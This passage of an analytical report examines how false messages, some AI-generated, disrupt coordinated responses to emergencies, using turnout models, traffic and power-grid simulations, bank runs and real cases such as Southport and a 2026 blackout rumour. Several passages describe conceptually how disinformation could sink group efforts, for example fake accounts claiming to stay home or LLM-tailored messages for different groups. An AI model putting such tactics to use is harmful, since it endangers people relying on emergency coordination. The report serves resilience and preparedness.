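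After a forgery, the county should say in its retraction that it did not send the message, because otherwise people may count it as the county's mistake. After an honest false alarm, the county should say what it knew when it issued the warning. If residents hear that "the river rose to within a foot of the top", they can see that they had a narrow escape. Without an explanation, they are left to assume that nothing happened. The public distinguishes honest misses from unjustified false alarms, so such explanations should at least reduce resentment. The evidence that they change behaviour is weaker, because people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they acted.

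Giving a probability with the warning has better support. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding the chance of frost improved both compliance and decisions, and it helped more than reducing false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game of costs and losses, found that definite advice was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because it implied too much certainty. Combining advice with a probability kept most of the benefits of both. Explaining how the risk had led to the advice was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

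A county could warn that a levee has a one in three chance of failing tonight and that everyone should leave by nine on the north road. If the levee holds, that doesn't prove the county wrong. Some residents will misread the number, and local engineers may not be able to estimate it well. Including a probability also doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can easily invent one.

Claims that true evidence is fake need a different response. Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate what a liar gains from such claims. In an emergency, the check has to come quickly and from someone the doubters believe. If the levee board dismisses the engineer's photograph, a second engineer or a local reporter standing at the same spot would be more convincing than another statement from the county.

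Issuing fewer warnings to preserve trust can backfire, because missed events also damage trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found. In Hembach-Stunden's experiment, missed events made people spend more on protection whether or not they got a warning, but in a real town a missed event could cause serious harm. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that forecasters could not have reduced tornado casualties by trading more missed tornadoes for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

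Apologies and new equipment help only if the false alarms stop. Seattle's utility told Carnation's residents that it had failed them and installed a new warning system. The new siren was too quiet at first, and after the utility upgraded it, the system gave its eighth false alarm. The utility then planned further tests, along with indoor alarms, evacuation signs and highway messages. Besides restoring confidence in the siren, these extra signals could help residents check it. If the siren sounds while the indoor alarms stay silent and the highway signs show nothing, residents have good reason to suspect a fault, but if the signals run independently and they all give the warning, people can leave at once without asking anybody.

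## Acting together when people doubt what others will do

Residents of the river town may check the county's alert, conclude that it is genuine, and still not act on it. Suppose the county asks in the alert for help with a low stretch of the levee, which 60 people with sandbags could raise before the water arrives. A resident who believes the alert may still stay home if she expects only 20 others to come, because 21 people can't finish the barrier and she would lose an hour she needs for packing.

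How much other people's choices matter depends on the action.

| Action | Effect of other people's choices | How false messages could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Going upstairs in a flood, or to the basement in a tornado | Almost none | By changing what a person believes about the danger |
| Building a flood barrier, or leaving money in a shaky bank | The action is worth taking only if enough others take it | By making people doubt that others will join |
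| Driving out on the only road, or using electricity at peak times | The action gets worse as more people take it | By sending too many people to one place at one time |

During milling, neighbours' behaviour mostly gives a resident evidence about the danger. In the cases of the barrier and the road, it also changes what the resident's own action achieves. Even an engineer who knew exactly how high the river would rise would need to know how many people were coming to the levee.

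### A barrier that needs 60 people

Suppose 100 residents could help, and each will come only if she thinks the barrier has at least a 50% chance of success. A resident who comes needs at least 59 of the other 99 to join her. If each of them comes independently with probability *p*, the chance of success is:

$$P=\sum_{k=59}^{99}\binom{99}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{99-k}$$

| Chance that each of the others comes | Chance of success if she comes | Does she come? |
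|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Under 4% | No |
| 0.55 | 21% | No |
| 0.59 | Just under 50% | No |
| 0.60 | 58% | Yes |
| 0.65 | 89% | Yes |

She goes to the levee if her estimate is 0.60 but stays home if it is 0.55. If the other 99 make the same estimate and follow the same rule, that drop of five percentage points cuts turnout from 100 to zero, even though all 100 still believe the warning. To lower her estimate that much, false messages only have to convince her that one in twelve of the people she was counting on will drop out. Posts from a few dozen accounts, each claiming that its owner is staying home, could do that without disputing anything the county has said about the flood.

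Thinking harder doesn't help her decide. If she realizes that everyone else is making the same calculation, an estimate of 0.60 means that everybody will come, and 0.55 means that nobody will. Both outcomes are stable, because nobody wants to stay away if the barrier is certain to succeed or work on it alone if it is certain to fail.

The example assumes that everyone has the same 50% threshold, that everyone decides at the same moment without seeing the others, and that 59 people achieve nothing. It also assumes that people decide independently, which probably exaggerates the drop in her chance of success. Suppose instead she thinks the townspeople are equally likely to be willing, in which case each comes with probability 0.70, or reluctant, in which case each comes with probability 0.50. The average is still 0.60, and her chance of success is about 51%. If false messages lower both probabilities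 by five percentage points, her chance falls to about 45%. This drop is much smaller than the one from 58% to 21%, but she still stays home because 45% is below her threshold.

Visible commitment can reverse the result. Suppose ten residents are already filling sandbags in plain view. She now needs 49 of the remaining 89 people, and even if each has only a 0.55 probability of coming, the chance of success is about 54%. With 20 people at the levee, it is about 87%. She can also expect more of the other residents to come, because they can see the volunteers too. If the same 20 people had promised the county privately, she would still think the chance was 21%.

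This problem differs from free riding, in which people hope others will do the work for them. The resident in the example would gladly carry sandbags if enough others did. In an account for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, the political scientist Chwe recalls that researchers on collective action in the late 1980s mostly studied free riding and paid less attention to how people communicate. Real towns also have free riders, and someone who sees 80 people at the levee may decide they can manage without him.

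### Knowing what others know

The volunteers at the levee are useful partly because people can see one another looking at them. This comes close to creating common knowledge, a concept that the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell defined in 1969. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that public ceremonies and rallies work by creating common knowledge. Each member of the audience hears the message and sees that the others have heard it too. In *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities*, Postrel gives the example of a president's inauguration. Everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching too, so they all know whom the others recognize as president.

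Private messages are a poor substitute for a public signal. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) use a standard example in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. Two army divisions will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. One general sends a message naming the hour, but he can't safely attack until he knows it arrived. The second general can reply to confirm, but then he doesn't know whether his reply arrived. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be sure it was received. A single public signal solves the problem if each general can see the other watching it.

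People can't think through an endless chain of who knows what, so De Freitas and colleagues tested whether they use public events as a shortcut. Participants read stories in which two characters learned about something, such as a car crash. When the characters had seen it together, participants were on average 87.7% confident that the characters knew about the event. They were still 72.5% confident about statements with six layers of "she knows that he knows". Participants were far less confident in such statements when the characters had learned of the event separately.

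Participants also mistakenly credited the characters with unlimited shared knowledge 23.3% of the time when only one character knew that the other had heard about the event. A resident who has read the county's correction of a false message may assume that the whole street has read it, and go to a levee where nobody else turns up. The experiments used invented stories about two people, so they are better evidence that people use this shortcut than of how well it works for a whole town.

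The county's phone alert is close to a public event. Someone in a supermarket who hears 50 phones sound at once knows that everyone there has received it. Someone alone in her kitchen can infer that others have received it only if she knows how the system works. Neither learns whether the others believed the alert or are willing to carry sandbags. If the town has been talking about forged texts all week, a resident may be sure the alert is genuine and still suspect that her neighbours took it for a fake. Forgeries can therefore weaken a joint response even when they don't weaken anyone's own trust in warnings.

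People can coordinate without messages if they have common knowledge from before the emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a married couple separated in a department store. They have a good chance of finding each other because each goes to the part of the store that both know they both like. Similarly, a family that has already agreed to meet at the high school can go there without working out which texts are real.

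### When everyone sees the same wrong message

Public information is so useful for coordination that errors in it do extra damage. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show why with a model in which each person wants to do what the situation calls for and also to do roughly what others do. Everyone sees a *public signal*, *y*, and knows that the others see it. Each person also has a *private signal*, *x*, that nobody else sees. Both signals contain some error. If *r* is the weight people put on matching others, each person's best action, *a*, is:

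$$a=\frac{\alpha\,y+\beta(1-r)\,x}{\alpha+\beta(1-r)}$$

Here *α* and *β* are the precisions of the public and private signals. As *r* rises, people give less weight to what they have seen for themselves.

For example, residents might be deciding when to start work on the barrier. Everyone has received a message that says to start at eight o'clock. One resident can see the river from her window, and judging by the water, she thinks they should start at seven. She considers the message and what she sees equally reliable.

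| Weight on matching others | When she arrives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7:30 |
| 0.5 | 7:40 |
| 0.8 | 7:50 |

Her opinion of the message is the same in all three rows. She arrives later because she expects other people to follow it, and there is no point in standing at the levee alone. Morris and Shin stress that this overreaction can happen even when everyone is rational. A forged message can delay people who have good evidence of their own that it is wrong.

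They also found that more precise public information can leave people worse off overall when they already have good private information. This result is less relevant to a flood. In the model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society gains nothing when people agree, whereas the river town benefits from agreement because it gets the barrier built.

In the Morris and Shin model, the errors in people's signals are accidental, but *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) adds a regime that distorts the signals on purpose. Citizens can overthrow the regime only if enough of them join an uprising. They don't know how strong it is, and it can use propaganda to seem stronger. Citizens allow for this, but they can't tell how much of the apparent strength is real. Each also expects the others to see similar signs of strength and stay at home,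 which is a further reason to do the same.

Plentiful information helps the regime when the regime can bias the sources, because citizens then receive many signals that all lean the same way. Sources that the regime can't easily bias can reduce its chances of survival. Manipulation would fail if citizens knew exactly how much exaggeration to subtract.

In the river town, someone who wanted the barrier to fail could spread claims that the water is rising too fast for sandbags. Posting a hundred such claims from accounts he controls would help him, but residents would be harder to mislead if they could check a river gauge he can't alter. The citizens in Edmond's model, however, know who is lying and in which direction. Residents reading anonymous posts don't know whether the writer wants them to overestimate or underestimate the flood, so they will probably correct for the bias less well. Both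 models are theoretical, so we can't use them alone to tell how large these effects are in real emergencies.

### Too many people on one road

Crowding causes the opposite problem, because each person does best when others stay away. Suppose 1,500 cars need to leave by the north road, which carries 600 an hour. If they spread out evenly between six and nine, 500 leave each hour and there is no queue. If a false message about a later deadline keeps everyone at home until eight, only 600 cars get out by nine and the last leaves at half past ten. Even if only half the drivers wait until eight, 150 cars are still in the queue at nine.

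True messages can cause jams too. If the county announces at seven that the road is clear, everybody may set off at once. The county would do better to give each street its own departure time and publish the whole schedule, so that people on Mill Street can see that their turn comes at eight and nobody has forgotten them.

Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) simulated how false traffic reports might affect Chicago in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*. Their model had more than five million car journeys in a day, with an average length of 22.6 minutes, close to the 23.2 minutes American drivers report. They then assumed that false reports of trouble at ten places would cause 25%, 50% or 75% of drivers to avoid those places.

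When 25% of drivers followed the reports, about 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer than usual. At 75%, about 29,300 did, or only about 0.6% of all journeys. When half of drivers followed the reports, 9.3% of journeys became slower and 7.3% became faster, partly because traffic can flow better elsewhere when some streets are out of use. False messages that drew drivers towards one shop caused heavy congestion near it but hardly affected journeys that stayed more than a kilometre away.

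The weak point is the assumed rate at which people follow the messages. Waniek and colleagues showed 3,301 people a text about an accident, and 89% rated their likelihood of following it at 6 or more out of 10, but they were answering an online survey, with no journey to make and no traffic to look at. The researchers accept that people may overstate what they would do, so they tried a range of rates. Their simulated drivers also take the shortest route and don't react to jams, whereas many real drivers use navigation apps that would steer them around the worst ones. The river town, however, would be more vulnerable than Chicago because it has only one safe road, while Chicago has thousands of alternative streets.

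Electricity works in a similar way. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) simulates London households receiving a false offer of cheap electricity during the evening peak. It is sensible for each household to charge a car then, but if enough do so at once, power lines overload and switch off. The damage depends heavily on how much spare capacity the lines have. The table assumes that 17% of people follow the message and 20% have electric cars.

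| Extra peak demand each line can carry | Consumers who lose power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

To estimate how many people would follow such an offer, Raman and colleagues surveyed 5,124 people and converted their answers into probabilities. An answer of 5 out of 10 meant a 50% chance of acting under one conversion and 12.5% under a more cautious one. They also tried several assumptions about how people forward messages. If the sender reached 30% of the population directly, and 15% had electric cars, between 9.4% and 26.8% of people would follow the offer. The resulting blackout would affect between 5.6% and 100% of residents.

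That range is too wide to show how likely a blackout is. The simulation does show that spare capacity would prevent one, because it limits the damage whatever people believe. The same is true of roads and, as the queueing example showed, of emergency call centres.

### Runs on banks

Keeping money in a bank is the best-known case of an action that depends on what others do. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Leaving money there is safe if most other customers do the same. In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

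The rumour about Britain's Metro Bank in May 2019 shows how a false message and visible behaviour can reinforce each other. The bank had disclosed an accounting mistake that January, and its shares had fallen from a high of 4,040 pence in March 2018 to 475 pence, according to Bank Innovation's *A WhatsApp rumor challenges a challenger bank* (2019). A WhatsApp message then said the bank was in financial difficulty and told customers to empty their accounts and safety deposit boxes. Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire* describes further rumours that the bank would not open on Monday and that customers would lose anything left in the boxes.

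Queues formed at several Metro Bank branches in west London. Levy (2019), in *Metro Bank assures customers their money is safe as rumours set in*, reports that pictures of the queues spread on Twitter and frightened other customers. The pictures were genuine, and even people who disbelieved the rumour had reason to worry when they saw others acting on it. Somebody could now use AI to produce such a picture before anyone had queued.

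The bank denied the rumour and survived. The Financial Times article *Metro panic shows need for more proactive regulation* (2019) put the number of people emptying their safety deposit boxes at a few dozen and called it irresponsible to compare the case with Northern Rock, a British bank that collapsed after a run in 2007. Emptying these boxes doesn't weaken a bank, because the bank can't lend their contents. The case is therefore poor evidence that a rumour can bring down a bank, though it is good evidence that one can start a queue.

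Deposit insurance probably helped. In 2019 Britain guaranteed deposits of up to £85,000 per customer at each bank, so most people would have got their money back whatever other customers did. With the guarantee, leaving money in the bank is like going upstairs in a flood, because it is safe even if nobody else does it. The guarantee doesn't cover the contents of safety deposit boxes, which may be one reason so much of the alarm was about them.

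A 2025 British study by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tried to estimate how AI-generated rumours could affect banks. It showed 500 people AI-generated examples. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27.2% said somewhat likely. The researchers projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money, or about £3.3 million at an average balance of £8,267. They estimated that each £10 spent on advertising could move as much as £1 million.

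These projections assume that people would mostly do what they say they would. Survey participants read the material because someone asked them to, while most people scroll past an advertisement. Moving money is also more trouble than ticking a box, and few people would empty their accounts without checking first. If only 1% of those who saw the advertisements withdrew their whole balance, 1,000 advertisements would move about £83,000.

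The survey could also understate how many people would withdraw their money. Participants answered alone, without seeing a queue or hearing that a relative had already withdrawn everything, and such signals turn a rumour into a bank run. Revolut's head of financial crime told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Four imagined crises

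A banking crisis is also among the four scenarios in the January 2026 report on epistemic security by Demos and CETaS. Seger describes how it unfolds:

1. Hostile states spend months exaggerating real weaknesses in British banks.
2. Investigators uncover small but genuine thefts from accounts.
3. Critics present the thefts as proof of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
4. Rumours and deepfakes of trusted financial figures set off a rush to withdraw.
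5. Banking apps fail under the load.
6. One bank asks the Treasury for emergency support, which people take as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Much of this sequence is about what depositors expect of one another. By the last step, even someone who had recognized every deepfake would be wise to withdraw their money, because the apps really are failing and a bank needs rescuing.

In another scenario, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes implicating a minority community lead to violent retaliation against it. In the third, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence undermine the courts. In the last, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

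These scenarios, like those of the 2020 exercise, are based on expert judgement, not measurement. Seger argues that each step has precedents, but a chain of plausible steps can still be improbable. If each of the six steps above had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about 12% of the time. Seger also points out that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if we also knew how many of the crises imagined in such exercises never happened.

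A July 2026 report for Britain's National Preparedness Commission modelled three further crises, including a natural disaster, and drew on 12 interviews and two expert roundtables (Crest Advisory, 2026). Such work is useful because it shows which failures would make one another worse. In the banking scenario, an app outage would be one of the few pieces of real evidence that the panic was justified, so a bank would remove that evidence by keeping its app running.

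### Agencies that need the same picture

Police, firefighters and ambulance crews have to coordinate as well. In the river town, the police could open both lanes of the north road to outbound traffic and nearly double the number of cars that get out. That is safe only if ambulance crews know not to enter town by that road. The police also have to know that the crews know, or they will keep one lane clear for ambulances. A single false message telling the ambulance service that the road is still open in both directions could make the plan fail, even if everyone else has the right information.

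Emergency managers call a common record of events a *situation picture*. In *How to Act Next?*, Mangelkramer and Shulman regard it as key to shared awareness in a disaster. They used workshops to explore how organizations with different ideas about the future could agree on an ideal system for 2040. Agencies may therefore want different things from the same situation picture even without an attacker.

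A shared record reduces the risk that the fire service and the police act on different reports. But like any public signal, one false report can mislead everyone at once, so each entry should give its source and whether anyone has confirmed it. An entry such as "Caller reports a breach at the old mill, no crew there yet" lets the police prepare without abandoning the north road. When agencies must carry out a decision together, a joint call is better than a chain of emails because everyone hears everyone else agree.

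### Different messages for different people

An attacker may do more damage by sending different messages to different groups, which is called *narrowcasting*, than by telling everyone the same lie. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* explains that people who receive conflicting information tend to reach conflicting conclusions, which makes it hard for them to act together. In the river town, families on the east side might read that the barrier work has moved to the school, while Spanish speakers read that the county has called it off. An attacker can easily write a suitable version for each group with an LLM.

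Suppose 40 of the 100 residents who could help receive a false message cancelling the work. The barrier then needs all of the other 60. Even if each of them is 95% likely to come, a resident who turns up has only about a 5% chance of being joined by all the other 59. If the 60 don't know about the false message, they will go to the levee, fail, and perhaps not bother next time.

Narrowcast messages are also hard to correct. Officials and reporters can see a false claim on television, but a claim in a private group may reach only people who have no reason to doubt it. Business Insider reported this problem in the Metro Bank case, because the rumour spread inside encrypted WhatsApp chats. Staff at the bank's Harrow branch were baffled when customers started queuing out of the door.

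Broadcasts and sirens help because people know that others are getting the same message. A local radio station can do the same with more detail than a siren, provided residents know in advance that everyone will turn to it. For a joint effort like the barrier, the station should also report how many people have arrived, such as "Forty-five people are at the levee and we need 15 more", because people who believe the warning still stay home when they doubt that enough others will come.

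Local meetings help more because people can see who agrees. Chwe notes that the builders of some American city halls, and of the much older ritual chambers called kivas, seated people in inward-facing circles. In a circle, each person can see that the others are paying attention. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) similarly suggests that a group that needs to act together should gather its members and have them declare face to face that they are willing. A show of hands at the fire station also excludes synthetic accounts, which can post hundreds of promises to help.

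But meetings take time, and they miss people who are at work or can't leave home. They can also backfire. If the county calls everyone to the fire station and only 15 people come, those 15 and everyone they tell will know that the barrier won't get built. The county could reduce that risk by first quietly asking 20 reliable people to fill sandbags at the levee, then calling the rest of the town once those 20 have started.

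## What recorded emergencies show

Much of the evidence so far comes from models, surveys and simulations. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have also linked AI to false messages in many real emergencies, but often they show only that AI-generated material was circulating at the time. To count a case as evidence that AI disrupted the response, we would need to know what AI produced, what shows that AI produced it, how many people at risk saw it, what they did after seeing it, and whether they would have done the same without it.

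The counterfactual is the hardest part, because people who don't see an AI fake may see some other false message. Suppose *n* people in danger see the fake and a share *a* of them do something harmful because of it. Without AI, *n′* people would have seen some other false message, and a share *a′* would have acted on that. Then:

$$\text{harm due to AI} = n\,a - n'\,a'$$

If 10,000 people see an AI video and 3% stay at home because of it, 300 people are in danger. If 8,000 would otherwise have seen old footage with a false caption, and 3% of them would have stayed at home, 240 people would have been in danger without AI, so AI accounts for 60 of the 300. In a small town where nobody would have made a fake by hand, *n′* is zero and AI accounts for all 300.

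| Case | Material made with AI | Behaviour on record | Would the harm have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maui fires, 2023 | Pictures in posts by China-linked accounts | Some survivors reportedly avoided federal aid | Very probably |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | Pictures of supposed victims | Aid workers suspended home visits | Almost certainly |
| Southport stabbings, 2024 | Anti-Muslim pictures | Riots | Very probably |
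| Liverpool parade crash, 2025 | Not established | No riots | No comparable harm |
| US–Iran conflict, 2026 | Videos and pictures of fighting | None | Unknown |
| American doomsday rumours, 2026 | Possibly an altered video of the president | Stockpiling, which began before the video | Probably |

### Maui and Hurricane Helene

Bittle recounts that the Maui fires began when a broken power pole sparked against dry vegetation. FEMA then saw accounts linked to China spreading a rumour that a "weather weapon" had caused the fires. Microsoft found that some of the posts used AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses.

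The pictures may have attracted attention, but there were plenty of real pictures of burning roads and houses on Maui. The more damaging rumour, that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, didn't need a picture. Bittle explains that the rumour brought back traumatic memories of colonization. Officials feared it would put some survivors off applying. If it did, Hawaii's history probably did more than any software to make it believable. Measuring the effect would mean finding households that were eligible for aid but never applied, and asking them why.

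Hurricane Helene killed more than 200 people in the south-eastern United States in September 2024. Politicians and ordinary users spread false claims about the relief effort, including that FEMA would give survivors no more than $750 each. The best-known AI fake showed a crying girl in a boat, holding a puppy. It appealed to sympathy but contained no instructions.

In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, FEMA suspended door-to-door visits in part of North Carolina because of a report that armed militia were hunting its staff. Sheriff's deputies arrested one armed man and concluded that he had acted alone. Aid workers moved to fixed sites for a time, which would have been hardest on survivors without a car. This disruption is documented, but nothing connects it to AI. A list of disasters "involving AI" could still include Helene because an AI-generated image of a girl holding a puppy circulated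 after the storm.

### Southport and Liverpool

On 29 July 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. People on social media soon gave the attacker a false name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Channel3Now, a website that looked like an American news outlet, repeated the name in an article and later apologized. The attacker was born in Cardiff. Rioting began in Southport the next evening and spread to other towns, where crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

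Seger blames delays in official reporting for letting false stories about the attacker spread. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, researchers think social media algorithms and influential political figures helped amplify these claims.

People did use AI after the attack. One AI-generated picture showed bearded men outside Parliament, one of them with a knife, behind a crying child. Stockwell (2026) argues in *Riot Starter* that AI can make a crisis like this worse, and the picture may have made some people angrier. But the core of the rumour was a false name, which anybody could type in seconds. Oh and colleagues write that AI has cut the time needed to produce and spread disinformation from days to minutes. That matters much less when the disinformation is a name. Even if Channel3Now used AI to write its article,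 a person could have written its few paragraphs almost as quickly.

The Southport case is strong evidence that false messages can contribute to violence when reliable information is lacking, but it is weak evidence about AI. The riots are well documented, since police arrested more than a thousand people.

In May 2025, a man drove a car into crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade and injured more than 100 people. False claims about him spread immediately. By one estimate, inauthentic accounts produced about 40% of the activity around one of these claims. An inauthentic account has a false identity, but a person may run it by hand, so the figure doesn't measure AI use. The other 60% or so of the activity came from accounts that may have belonged to real people.

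Within about two hours, police in Liverpool announced that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. No riots followed. Releasing this information so quickly probably helped, but public anger might have differed anyway, because three children died at Southport and nobody died at Liverpool. The suspects' ages also mattered, because the Southport suspect was 17 and English law makes it harder to name someone that young.

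### What 145 million views could mean

Cyabra, which sells tools for finding fake accounts, reported that tens of thousands of accounts had spread false material about the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, and that this material had received 145 million views. *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, refers to hundreds of millions of views in the same period for fabricated videos, invented battle scenes and satellite images that may be synthetic.

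A view usually means that a post appeared on a screen. One person can account for many views, and some viewers may be fake accounts. A viewer may also be thousands of miles from the fighting, recognize that the post is fake, or have no decision that depends on it.

Suppose each person who saw any of the material saw 20 posts, 5% of these people lived where missiles might fall, and 2% of those believed something that affected whether they took shelter. Under these invented assumptions, the material would have affected one person's decision about shelter for every 20,000 views.

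| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Views | 145 million |
| People who saw at least one post | 7.25 million |
| Of these, people living in danger | 362,500 |
| Of these, people misled about whether to shelter | 7,250 |

If each of the three assumptions is off by a factor of three in either direction, the last number could be anywhere from about 270 to about 196,000. The total number of views is therefore a very poor measure of how many people were in greater danger. It probably appears in so many reports because it is easy to collect.

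CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* notes that there is no established framework for measuring the effects of foreign states' disinformation, so decision-makers struggle to tell which incidents are doing harm and need a response.

### How unrelated outages became a doomsday story

In November 2026, posts on American social media predicted a 90-day nationwide blackout and told people to stock up on food and water. The story was made mostly of real events. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes those events and the official explanations for them.

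| Date in 2026 | Real event | Official explanation | Place in the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The Pentagon announces FORTRESS, a plan to make military bases more self-sufficient | Readiness for disruptions | Probably the source of the 90 days, which later reports gave as the target for bases |
| 22 October | Britain asks households to keep three days of supplies | General preparedness | A sign that governments expected trouble |
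| 12–14 November | Microsoft services fail | Technical problems | The blackout has begun |
| 13 November | All American airline departures stop for more than four hours | A contractor's work on a router in Arkansas | The blackout has begun |
| 16–17 November | Faults hit several banks, Apple services and an internal network at the National Security Agency | Separate technical problems | More signs of a coordinated attack |
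| 17 November | FEMA tests the Emergency Alert System on television and radio | Federal rules require a test at least every three years | The day of the blackout |

FEMA had announced the test two months earlier, before any of the outages, but someone who heard of it only that week could easily think the government was preparing for something. On 16 November, CNN also reported American intelligence that Iran was developing plans for a possible radioactive or chemical attack in Washington. Iran denied this.

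Milling would not have cleared this up quickly. A person who looked up the flight stoppage, the bank faults or the alert test would have found that each was real. Only the connection between them was false, and it is much harder to look up a connection that doesn't exist. Even careful reporting could make the pattern look stronger. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* (2026) lists 13 faults since 12 November, with the cause each company gave. Large companies have faults all the time, so anyone who starts listing them will find many.

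The rumour's one weakness was that it gave a date, so anybody could see on 18 November that the lights were still on. AI-generated storm warnings without a date can circulate for months.

### Did AI play any part?

The most prominent fake was a TikTok video, posted on 14 November, in which President Trump seemed to announce the blackout from the White House briefing room. PolitiFact found the original footage, from 9 November, in which he made no such announcement, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The account that posted the video had also posted other manipulated videos of Trump and was promoting cryptocurrency for people to buy before the blackout.

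"Manipulated" could mean that someone cloned Trump's voice with AI, hired an impressionist or cut up the original recording. AI is the most likely method for such a video in 2026, but PolitiFact's comparison with the original shows only that the footage was altered.

Another fake was a post in Trump's name that recommended storing 90 days of food and water and told people to withdraw their cash. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) did not find the post on his Truth Social account or in an archive of his posts there. The fake is a few paragraphs of text, so anyone could have typed it.

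According to Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026), the theories that spread online included attacks by rogue AI bots. Fear of AI may have made the story more popular, but it is not evidence that AI wrote it. The best-supported example of AI-made material connected with the rumours is the false safety advisory in the name of Mississippi's governor, which did not appear until December.

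Without AI, there would still have been real outages, an alert test on the 17th, and people inclined to connect them. AI may have added a convincing video of the president. The case is reasonable evidence of how a false story forms from real events and what a scammer can add to it, but it can't show that AI-generated messages caused the alarm.

### Whether people stockpiled

Sales figures are available for this case, unlike most others. The figures below come from Lichtenberg's *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (2026), except for Costco's November sales, which come from CFi.CN's *AI电网危机恐慌下 Stifel揭秘Costco销售大增* (2026).

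| Measure | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive generators on Costco's website, 15 November | 21 of 26 models sold out | Depends on how many Costco had in stock |
| Sales at Survival Frog, which sells emergency supplies, 27 October–16 November | Up 450% on earlier weeks | One small company's own figure |
| Costco's US sales, four weeks to 1 November | Up 8.1% on the previous year, the same as for the first nine weeks of Costco's fiscal year | Covers only the start of the buying |
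| Costco's US sales, November | Up 8.7% on the previous year | Includes Black Friday |
| Cash in circulation, week to 11 November | About 3% more than a year earlier | Ends before the bank faults |

Some people clearly did stockpile. Costco's finance chief said that sales of rice, canned goods, water, generators and batteries rose towards the end of October, seemingly because of concerns on social media. But this barely affected total sales. Costco's American shops took 8.7% more in November 2026 than a year before, compared with a baseline of 8.1%. In March 2020, by contrast, American toilet paper sales on one day were 734% higher than a year before.

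The timing is stronger evidence that the fakes didn't cause the buying. Lichtenberg points out that the buying began more than two weeks before the Microsoft outage, and the video of Trump appeared two days after the outage. The video therefore can't have started the buying, though it may have prolonged it. The British campaign, reports about the Pentagon's plans and a wave of cyberattacks also came in late October, and any of them could have led people to buy batteries. According to CFi.CN, analysts at the investment bank Stifel attribute part of November's growth to well-off members who feared that AI would bring down the power grid, but warn against treating that growth as a long-term trend.

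The buying was not clearly harmful. Many governments want households to keep some food and water, and buying rice over several weeks is closer to preparation than to panic. But a shortage of generators could hurt someone who depends on an electric oxygen machine, and mass withdrawals of cash could hurt a bank. The cash figures end too early to show whether people followed the advice in the forged post.

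FEMA responded to the rumours on Facebook, saying "there is no secret emergency happening here". The test went ahead on the 17th. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford that most such theories soon fade, and warned against treating viral posts as evidence that many people have changed their beliefs.

### When the response held

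Emergencies that go fairly well despite fakes get less attention. Liverpool may be an example, though it isn't clear how much of the false material came from AI. Trains were running over the Lancaster bridge again within about an hour and a half of the fake picture that showed it damaged. Hawaii evacuated its coast in July 2025 although a chatbot had wrongly indicated that the tsunami warning was over. The forged police press conference after the Bondi shooting caused confusion, but it isn't known to have sent officers or the public to the wrong place.

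At the end of November 2026, a video of major flooding in downtown San Francisco spread on X. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (December 2026) gives good grounds for thinking that AI made it. The video had appeared on TikTok with a label saying it was AI-generated, a detection service rated it 99.6% likely to be AI-generated, and there were no news reports of flooding in the area. The evidence of AI is stronger here than for Southport or the doomsday rumours, but there was no emergency for the video to disrupt, and residents could see for themselves that there was no flood.

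In other emergencies, the response failed for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. During the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, AI-generated pictures showed the Hollywood sign in flames, though it was unharmed. Most of the people who died in one of the fires, the Eaton Fire, were in western Altadena, where evacuation orders came hours after the fire started. A study that recorded only whether AI fakes circulated and whether people died would have made the pictures look far more dangerous than they were.

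### Fifteen crises with AI in them

The widest review of such cases is *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald published for CETaS in February 2026. They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats played a role. Poland Insight reports that the threats included deepfakes, bot networks and attempts to corrupt AI training data.

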